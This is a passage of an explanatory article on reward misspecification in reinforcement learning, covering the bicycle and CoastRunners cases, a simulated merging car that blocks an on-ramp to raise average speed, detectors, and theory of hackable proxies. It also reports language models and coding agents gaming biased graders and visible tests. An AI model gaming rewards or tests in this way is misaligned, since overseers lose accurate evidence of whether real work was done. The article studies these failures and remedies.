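# Reward specification as a source of risk in reinforcement learning

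## Reward functions, policies and task specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. After every action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. People write the reward function, which is the rule that produces this number, but they don't write the program's behaviour. *Part 1*, a tutorial from the American AI company OpenAI, lists among the method's successes programs that play Go, Dota and Atari games, and controllers for robots in simulation and in the real world.

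Much of reinforcement learning's appeal is that the trainer does not need to know the right answers. In supervised learning, the trainer shows the program examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, as Randløv (1998) pointed out in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the trainer only has to say which states of the system are good and which are bad. Someone who knows only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess program by rewarding wins and punishing losses. Randløv's strongest example was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and came to handle one opening differently from the experts. When people worked through the probabilities, they found that the program's way was better. But because the trainer does not specify the right answers,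 a program can also find a strategy that collects a great deal of reward and is no use to anyone.

### The learning loop

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in published driving research and describes the set-up of one study in detail. In that study, a simulated car has to learn to cross a busy intersection. The car makes a decision every 200 milliseconds, following the same loop each time.

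1. The program (the field's word is "agent") receives an observation, for example the car's own speed and the positions of the vehicles its sensors can pick up. Observations are usually partial. A cyclist behind a parked lorry is part of the world and missing from the observation.
2. The policy, which is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, picks an action such as accelerating or braking. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and a large set of adjustable numbers determines how it responds.
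3. The simulator works out where everything is 200 milliseconds later, and the reward function produces its number. In this study the car gets −0.01 for every step that passes, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the policy, so that actions which led to more reward become likelier and actions which led to less become rarer. Some algorithms do this at every step and others after a batch of runs.

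A run ends when the car gets across, hits something or runs out of time, which is 20 seconds in the simpler version of the task, and the simulator then starts another. During training, the program also has to try actions that do not look best so far, to learn whether any of them are better.

### Return, expected return and discounting

Single rewards matter less than their total. The sum of the rewards over a whole run is the return:

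G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps. Suppose the car crosses safely in four seconds. That is 20 steps, so G = 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8. A car that crashes after two seconds gets 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1, and a car that never moves gets −1 when its 20 seconds run out.

Traffic differs from run to run, so one return is weak evidence of how good a policy is. The usual score for a policy π is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over all the runs it might produce. A pushy policy that takes four seconds and crashes in 5 runs out of 100 scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−10.1), or about 0.26. A patient policy that waits for a wider gap, takes eight seconds and never crashes scores 1 − 40 × 0.01 = 0.6. The patient policy ranks higher, so a learning algorithm that works will end up closer to it. Changing only the collision penalty, from −10 to −1, raises the pushy policy's score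 to about 0.71 and reverses the ranking.

Many systems also count later rewards for less than early ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Another study in the survey by Knox and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and steps of 100 milliseconds, so a reward of 1 that is five seconds (50 steps) ahead counts for 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, which is negligible in practice.

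The discount factor and the length of a step therefore largely determine the horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses thought experiments about a self-driving car to show what could go wrong. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign. If it is too long, the car may drive well under the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles away, which would infuriate the drivers behind it. Setting the horizon is as much a decision about how the car should drive as a technical choice.

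### What the designer fixes before learning starts

The reward function is one part of the task specification, which covers everything the designer fixes before learning begins.

| Part | Example for a car | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | −0.01 per step, −10 for a crash, +1 for arrival | The designer, who may write it or adopt an existing score |
| Observations | Own speed, positions of nearby vehicles | The designer, within what the sensors can measure |
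| Actions | Steering angle and acceleration, or a few commands such as "speed up" | The designer, within what the vehicle can do |
| Horizon | Discount factor of 0.99, steps of 200 milliseconds | The designer, often by following the field's habits |
| End conditions | Arrival, collision, 20 seconds elapsed | The designer |
| Training environment | The simulated roads, the other traffic, the starting positions | The designer, or whoever built the simulator |

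The learning algorithm chooses none of these. It finds a policy, given all of them.

Referring to "the designer" is a simplification, because much of a specification is inherited. Knox and colleagues give the discount factor as an example. The textbook view is that a task with a definite end should have no discounting in the problem itself, yet nearly all the driving papers discount because it helps current algorithms learn. These choices can also be hard for an outsider to find. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, end conditions and step length. They got the missing details for the others by writing to the researchers.

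The omissions matter because each part limits what the system can learn. In one of those ten papers, a collision appears to be impossible in the simulated task, so no policy could learn anything about avoiding one. Similarly, a policy whose observations left out pedestrians could not react to them, however large the penalty for hitting them.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the score that would capture what the designer or the people affected by the system want. Hardly anyone can write it down, so designers give the system a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it.

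Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place within a reasonable time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula in the robot, which might reward keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalize slowness and putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot turns out to do.

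One good reason designers settle for a proxy is that the real aim is hard to measure. A video app can record how long somebody watched, but not whether they enjoyed it. Driving is harder still because there are so many things to measure. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. A designer has to put a number on each and combine them into a single weighted total, although passengers, taxi companies, regulators and people living along the road would not agree on the weights. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure how well such a total matches those people's interests.

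The other reason is that reward for the real aim may come too rarely to learn from. Half an hour of driving in steps of 200 milliseconds is 9,000 decisions. If the only reward is for arriving, a beginner that never arrives gets zero whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better. Even when a signal does come, it is hard to know which action led to it. Randløv describes a bicycle that falls over after its handlebars turn a little one way, then the other, then back again, and it is unclear which of the three turns caused the fall. Designers often get round this by adding reward for behaviour that should help along the way, which is called reward shaping.

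Proxies often work well, and Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks with good-enough proxies, such as labelling a fixed set of images correctly. A proxy can also differ from the true reward harmlessly. Doubling every reward in the intersection task, for example, does not change how the policies rank. Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that changes which policies rank best. It can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Knox and colleagues remark that the term "reward hacking" is a little unfair to the program, which has correctly optimised a faulty function.

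### A bicycle and a boat

In one of the earliest well-known cases, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, a program first had to learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright. At each step it received the bicycle's lean and the lean's rate of change, along with the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It could apply force to the handlebars or shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Randløv reports that the program needed about 500 falls on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. The proxy in this task was nearly identical to the aim, and the method worked.

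Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then set the harder task of balancing while riding to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each circle, the program earned reward while the bicycle headed towards the goal and lost none while it headed away.

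Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track, three moves from the last position before the goal. Each move along the track has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, so riding straight there returns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the track, which raises the return of the direct ride to 106. But moving forward and then back now returns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this indefinitely. After 107 repetitions it has collected more than the direct ride returns, and it is back where it started. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each backward move, so that moving forward and back returns −2, as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to added rewards that are not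 balanced in this way.

The second case is the video game CoastRunners, in which the player steers a boat round a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of the race and trained a program to maximise it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

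Randløv and Alstrøm built their proxy because a beginner reaches a distant goal too rarely to learn much from it, while OpenAI's came with the game and was easy to read off. Both programs learnt well, and the mistake was in the reward functions they were given. A program that had learnt badly would have let the bicycle fall or missed the targets. These two became good at what was rewarded, and a better algorithm or a longer training run would have made them better at going in circles.

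Two memorable cases cannot show how common such mistakes are. Knox and colleagues saw no loophole as catastrophic as these in the 19 driving publications they surveyed, perhaps because researchers who tune a reward function by trial and error notice and patch the blatant ones. The bicycle and boat loopholes were easy to notice for anyone who watched a whole run. They would have been much harder to spot from a single move, since a smooth left turn looks the same whether or not it is part of an endless circle.

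Gilbert and colleagues generalise from this difference, claiming that the primary risks in ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision, whereas those in reinforcement learning come from how the designer defined the task. If they are right, somebody has to examine the definition before the system goes into use, because evaluating the system's behaviour afterwards will not be enough.

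## The merging car: how a proxy reward produces a harmful strategy

The faults in the bicycle and boat rewards were accidents. Working out when a faulty proxy does harm required introducing faults deliberately. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Across four simulated tasks, they set up nine pairs of rewards, each with a true reward and a proxy that differs from it in a known way. They trained the learning programs on the proxies alone and used the true rewards only to score the resulting policies.

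Pan and colleagues chose both rewards, so they could measure how far each policy fell short, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. They could also change one thing at a time, such as the size of the neural network or the length of training, and see how it affected each score. The four tasks were controlling cars on a highway, setting restrictions during a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and dosing insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

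### Joining the highway

The best-known result comes from a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible and slows down when the car in front gets too close. A learned policy controls the rest. For each car it controls, the policy receives the positions and speeds of that car and the cars immediately ahead and behind, and it outputs an acceleration. It does not observe the road as a whole or how long any car has been waiting.

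The usual illustration shows a single controlled car on the ramp, but the policy can control several at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which reuses the environment, describes a fleet. The policy in that paper takes in 50 numbers and outputs 10 at each step, and a run lasts 300 steps.

The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. In the same environment, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) weights commute time and acceleration at 1 each and headway, the gap to the car in front, at 0.1. The proxy uses the same three weights but replaces commute time with the vehicles' average speed.

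Speed is an easy substitute for commute time. Faster traffic usually gets people home sooner, and a sensor can measure a car's speed at any moment, while commute time is known only once the journey is over. A traffic engineer could substitute one for the other without thinking of it as a change of aim.

Small networks rewarded for average speed learned to merge the cars they controlled, and the cars on the main road slowed slightly to let them in. Larger networks with the same reward stopped the controlled cars on the ramp and kept them there, leaving the people inside stuck. Traffic on the main road no longer had to slow for merging cars, so the average speed rose.

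### Why stopping pays

As an invented example, suppose 20 cars on the main road and one on the ramp each have 1 km to travel. The stopped car never arrives, so its journey counts as 600 seconds.

| Invented example | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 main-road cars | 25 m/s | 28 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 22 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed (proxy)** | **24.9 m/s** | **26.7 m/s** |
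| Travel time of each main-road car | 40 s | 36 s |
| Travel time of the ramp car | 45 s | 600 s |
| **Mean travel time (true aim)** | **about 40 s** | **about 63 s** |

Stopping scores higher on the proxy reward, but it is much worse for the true aim because it makes the average journey more than 50% longer.

Stopping gives each of the 20 main-road cars an extra 3 m/s, a total of 60, and costs the ramp car 22. In general, if N cars on the main road each gain Δ and the ramp car would have merged at speed v, stopping raises the average speed whenever

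N × Δ > v

With seven cars on the main road, the gain would be 21, and merging would score higher. The same reward function can therefore produce ordinary merging on a quiet road and a blocked ramp on a busy one, so testing it only in light traffic would not reveal the problem.

A stuck car also affects the two measures differently. A car's speed cannot fall below zero, so the ramp car can lower the total speed by at most 22, however long it stands there, but its travel time has no upper limit. The main-road cars save a little over 4 seconds each, or 86 seconds in total. Once the ramp car's journey takes longer than about 131 seconds, its delay outweighs that saving, and any further waiting worsens the true score without changing the proxy.

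### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three kinds of error, and traffic has an example of each.

- **Wrong weights** (their term is misweighting). The proxy counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. If the true reward combines commute time with a penalty for acceleration, to limit emissions, a proxy with too small a penalty will tolerate cars that burn more fuel.
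- **Wrong measure** (ontological misspecification). The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. Congestion could mean long commutes or low speeds, and the merging car exploits the difference.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right kind of thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

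Some of these errors are easier than others to spot in the reward function. A reviewer can see a weight and argue about it. A wrong measure is harder to notice because the term and its name both seem sensible. An error of scope may not appear in the formula at all, because it can come from where the sensors are.

For each proxy, the researchers recorded whether it led to policies with low true reward and whether the true reward dropped suddenly as the network grew.

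| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | Low true reward? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
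| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned policies, four of them through a sudden shift. The remaining four proxies were also misspecified but did no harm by this test.

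Three of the four wrong measures did harm, compared with one of the four wrong weightings. The researchers picked the nine cases by hand, and nine is far too few to show that wrong weights are safer than wrong measures. A large enough error in a weight can also do harm, as the collision penalty in the intersection task showed.

The "no" entries are also less certain than they look. The table lists the small penalty for acceleration as harmless, but when the researchers later labelled policies for a different part of the study, they marked 7 of the 10 in the merging task's wrong-weights group as problematic. The table also lists the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement as harmless, but its true reward fell with longer training. The count of five out of nine therefore depends on what counts as harmful and on what one varies.

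### What happens as the program gets better

The central finding concerns capability. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" to mean the range of policies a program can effectively search, and they varied it in four ways.

The researchers mainly varied the size of the network, changing the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the task. In the harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. Stopping a car looks simpler than merging it, so it is not obvious why finding that strategy should take a larger network. The general explanation offered is that a larger network can represent more policies, so it is more likely to include one that exploits the fault.

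The other three variations were checks, because a larger network isn't always a more capable one.

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first. With further training on the proxy, the true reward fell.
- **Precision of actions.** In the traffic task, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a finer step, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward went down.
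- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic, they raised the rate of random testing, so that the policy had better information about infections. The proxy reward hardly changed and the true reward fell slightly.

All three results are in the same direction as the result for network size, but the evidence is thinner because the researchers made each check in a single task and the effect of better observations was small. Even so, the last two results are uncomfortable because engineers would normally count finer control and better sensors as safety improvements.

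In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* calls these drops "phase transitions", a term from physics for changes like the sudden freezing of steadily cooling water. On the ramp, the drop coincides with a change in behavior, as the controlled cars merge when the network is below the threshold size and stop when it is above. No intermediate network partly blocks the ramp, so there is no warning before the
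change.

Suppose a company tests three small networks, finds that the true reward is good each time, and extends the trend to a fourth, larger network. If the threshold lies between the third and fourth sizes, the forecast will be wrong, even though the proxy reward, which the company sees during training, will have risen as expected.

The epidemic case is less clear-cut than the merging car. Its proxy reward includes health and economic effects but omits political cost. A larger network tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one, before infections had visibly risen, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many public-health officials would call that good policy. It counts as a failure here because the true reward also accounts for the unrest that early restrictions might provoke, and how much weight that unrest deserves is a political judgement.

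### A proxy can look good in the data

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates well with the true reward, so a quick check of one against the other may not expose the problem. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy, using policies from the first 1% of training and policies that had reached the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive. It was lower after training but still high, even where reward hacking had occurred.

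The merging car, with average speed in place of commute time, is the only case for which the researchers report a negative correlation. Their most famous example is therefore atypical in this respect, and on this evidence a simple check might have caught the problem.

The correlation between average speed and commute time depends on whose driving is measured. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the merging task and compared the two rewards moment by moment under a policy that drives like a human. The correlation was clearly positive, with higher average speeds going with shorter commutes. People hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so in ordinary traffic a low average speed means congestion. An engineer who validated the proxy against recorded traffic would have found that it worked. Training then led the policy into situations absent from the recordings, where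 the correlation no longer held. Laidlaw and colleagues based their formal definition of reward hacking on this loss of correlation.

### Trying to detect the change

If the true reward is unavailable and the proxy looks fine, people need another way to detect the failure. Pan and colleagues created Polynomaly, a test for automatic detectors. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible, and has to classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, since these had generally behaved well. One of the researchers labelled the unknown policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

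At each step of a run, each detector they tried calculates a distance between the probabilities that the trusted policy and the policy being checked give to the possible actions. It then summarises the distances over the run by their average or range. A policy that acts very differently from the trusted one gets a high score and counts as suspect.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. Results varied widely between tasks. The detector that used the average of one distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, reached 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but 45.2% on the epidemic, worse than chance. A detector that used the range of another, the Hellinger distance, reached 88.1% on the epidemic but 57.1% on the merging task with the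 wrong scope. When the merging car was rewarded for average speed, the three detectors scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%.

Each detector fell below 60% in at least one case, and a user would not know in advance which one to trust. A more basic weakness is that the detectors measure how different a policy is from the trusted one, and a policy that drives better is also different. The researchers presented the detectors as baselines for others to improve on, and they are useful for that, but none would be an adequate safeguard on a road.

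### How far the result carries

All of this happened in simulators. The on-ramp simulation uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which describes how drivers follow the car ahead but not what they do when it has stopped for no reason. Real drivers might sound the horn, drive round it or call the police, and a blocked ramp would get attention within minutes. The simulation is good evidence that training on average speed can produce the strategy, but much weaker evidence about how long the strategy would last in use.

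The researchers also chose the errors themselves, picking plausible faults to see what faulty rewards do. The share that turned out harmful therefore can't be used to estimate what share of faults are harmful in reward functions that engineers are trying to get right. The driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed are better evidence on that point. The planted errors can show the direction of an effect when everything else stays fixed.

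The researchers also chose which reward to call "true". In their glucose task, the proxy measured health risk and the true reward was based on cost. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two in the same simulator and also found severe reward hacking. Training on either measure led to poor results on the other. Neither measure is wrong in itself, and someone has to decide which one the system should optimize.

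The blocked ramp has appeared again in later experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues started from a policy that imitated human-like driving and trained it further on average speed. The controlled car again stopped on the ramp, with others stuck behind it. The true reward in this task is negative, so closer to zero is better. The median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, was −57.38, compared with −2.28 for the imitation policy and −0.93 for a policy trained on the true reward. Training on the proxy had made the true reward about 25 times worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report the blocked ramp.

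These results rule out a fluke in one laboratory's training runs, but they are not independent tests of the whole finding. The later groups used the same simulator and were mainly studying remedies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy using comparisons between runs, and Liu and colleagues train against the worst reward the proxy might plausibly stand for. Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted their training settings to make sure hacking would occur, and they used only one size of network for the traffic task. Their work therefore confirms that the ramp gets blocked, but does not show whether the blocking begins suddenly at a particular network size.

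More recent evidence from language models shows sudden shifts over the course of training rather than with network size. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases in the scoring of a model's answers, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Where hacking occurred, it set in after a specific training step, and the proxy reward then kept climbing while the unbiased reward levelled off or fell. The timing varied widely, and no hacking appeared in two settings, possibly because the model so rarely produced the behaviour that the bias rewarded.

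A sudden shift can still be predictable. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming exercises and presents a method that forecasts when hacking will begin under a given training set-up, without carrying out the run. Its median error was 11.3%, a real improvement on extending a trend line. But the method relied on hundreds of earlier runs in which the hacking could already be recognised, and the builder of a new traffic controller would have no comparable data.

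Two studies weaken the claim that more capable systems hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluates AI agents that write software, using one set of tests the agents can see and a hidden set that checks whether the software really works. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, stronger models' scores fell less than weaker models' did, though even the strongest scored somewhat lower. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, even with the better reward design and clean data.

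The difference probably comes from what each proxy rewards most. Software that works properly also passes the visible tests, so a strong programmer can get full marks without gaming them, while a weak one has to write code that does little more than fit the tests. On the busy on-ramp, merging always scores lower than stopping. Blocking the ramp earns the highest score for average speed, so a better optimiser will eventually find that strategy.

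## When raising a proxy reward also raises the true one

Average speed was a good measure of traffic on the simulated highway until researchers trained a program to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Exam results, for instance, reflect what students know until the results matter so much that some students cheat.

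Optimising a proxy reward does not always end up lowering the true one. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small artificial environments, drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to get proxies at varying distances from the true reward. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Because these rewards were not designed for a purpose, the figure does not estimate how often engineers' proxies fail.

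### Pairs of rewards that never conflict

The strictest answer comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from one to the other raises one expected return and lowers the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

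Some unhackable pairs of rewards are uninteresting. A trivial reward gives every policy the same score, so it cannot conflict with any other reward, but a program cannot learn from it either. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, as when one is double the other. Designers would like something in between, a simpler reward that ignores some detail but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

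In some small settings, a proxy reward can be unhackable, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. In this example, the proxy can safely leave out rooms as long as their combined value is no greater than the value of any single room it includes.

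The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any reward, there is a second reward that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

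The result changes if the program can also act at random, with any probabilities. Over all such stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. The same holds over only the policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

Suppose a driverless bus chooses each morning whether to stay in the depot, serve a village, or serve both the village and a station. The operator values the two stops equally, but the proxy counts only the station, which has a ticket gate.

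| Policy | Village served | Station served | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the village only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serve both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Serve both one day in four, otherwise stay in the depot | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the bus has to follow one of the three fixed plans, the pair is unhackable. The proxy scores staying in the depot and serving the village equally, but it never ranks two plans in the wrong order. If the bus can choose at random, the policy in the last row becomes possible. That policy scores higher than serving the village on the proxy (0.25 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1), so the pair becomes hackable.

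The reason is geometric. Expected return is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward, so each policy can be treated as a point and each reward as a direction in which return increases. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A program that can randomise freely can make that change, because it can move slightly in any direction. If the program can choose among only three separate policies, the change may not lead to any of them.

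The bus example also shows that the theorem establishes little about harm. A program that fully maximised this proxy would serve both stops, which is what the operator wants. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a conflict of any size, and it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. The theorem does rule out a blanket guarantee for a simplified reward. A company choosing between five finished policies is in the finite case, but even there the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one the company has.

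Simulators have the same problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when a program can randomise freely, a simulator that ranks policies differently from reality must put some pair in the wrong order, again leaving aside trivial cases. The paper also proves a limit on the size of the error. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.001, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the simulated return of each policy is within about 0.1 of its real return, or 1% of the highest possible return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is longer and small errors have more time to add up, so the limit rises to about 10, or 10% of the highest possible return.

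### Leaving out something people care about

Maximizing the bus proxy did no harm because serving the station took nothing away from the village. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the things people want compete.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources such as money or attention, so beyond some point an agent can raise one only by lowering another. The more there is of an attribute, the less value another unit of resource adds.

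Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each gets a score, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. The scores below are invented to fit that limit and an assumption that no score can fall below zero.

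| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first, when lowering diversity and well-being from 7 to 6 raises revenue and quality from 1 to about 3.7. It is very bad by the end, when giving up the last point of diversity and well-being raises revenue and quality by only 0.07. The proxy rises throughout, so an agent rewarded only on the proxy has no incentive to stop at the midpoint.

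Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their assumptions, this happens whenever the designer omits at least one attribute. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, true utility eventually drops below any given level. The blocked ramp has much the same structure, since the cars share road space and the stopped car's delay has no upper limit.

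The result depends on the omitted features competing with the rewarded ones, and some do not. For example, smoother driving may reduce wear on the vehicle even if the reward does not include wear. The theorem also concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, and it does not establish when the true reward begins to fall. A training run may end well before then.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to raise the true reward by raising a proxy. In the first, the agent leaves unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to protect things that nobody has listed. In the second, people keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and leaves them able to change its reward.

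In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this result to argue that AI agents will do this more as they gain tools, because the aspects of quality multiply with every combination of tools, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. The paper assumes these growth rates, and its conclusion that hacking gets worse without limit depends on them.

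### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks the true aim in that setting. Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as human-like driving. A proxy qualifies if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

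This comparison involves far fewer policies than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give conditions under which a repaired proxy is unhackable even under that stricter definition, when the only policies considered are the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy.

The correlation covers only what the base policy does, so Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from it. The program maximises

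J(π, proxy) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

Here μ_π is the policy's occupancy measure, roughly the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far those shares differ from the base policy's. The weight λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, so a weaker correlation means a heavier penalty.

Suppose human-like drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp. If a new policy raises that to 0.2% and changes nothing else, √χ² is about 0.03. If the policy raises it to 20% instead, √χ² is about 6.3, roughly 200 times as much. The accompanying theorem guarantees a rise in true reward if the proxy gain, measured in units of σ, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). With r = 0.5, the guarantee requires a gain of about 0.03σ for the policy that stops 0.2% of the time and about 5.5σ for the one that stops 20% of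 the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with a penalty common in training chatbots, the KL divergence between the actions two policies would take in the same situation. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
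| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
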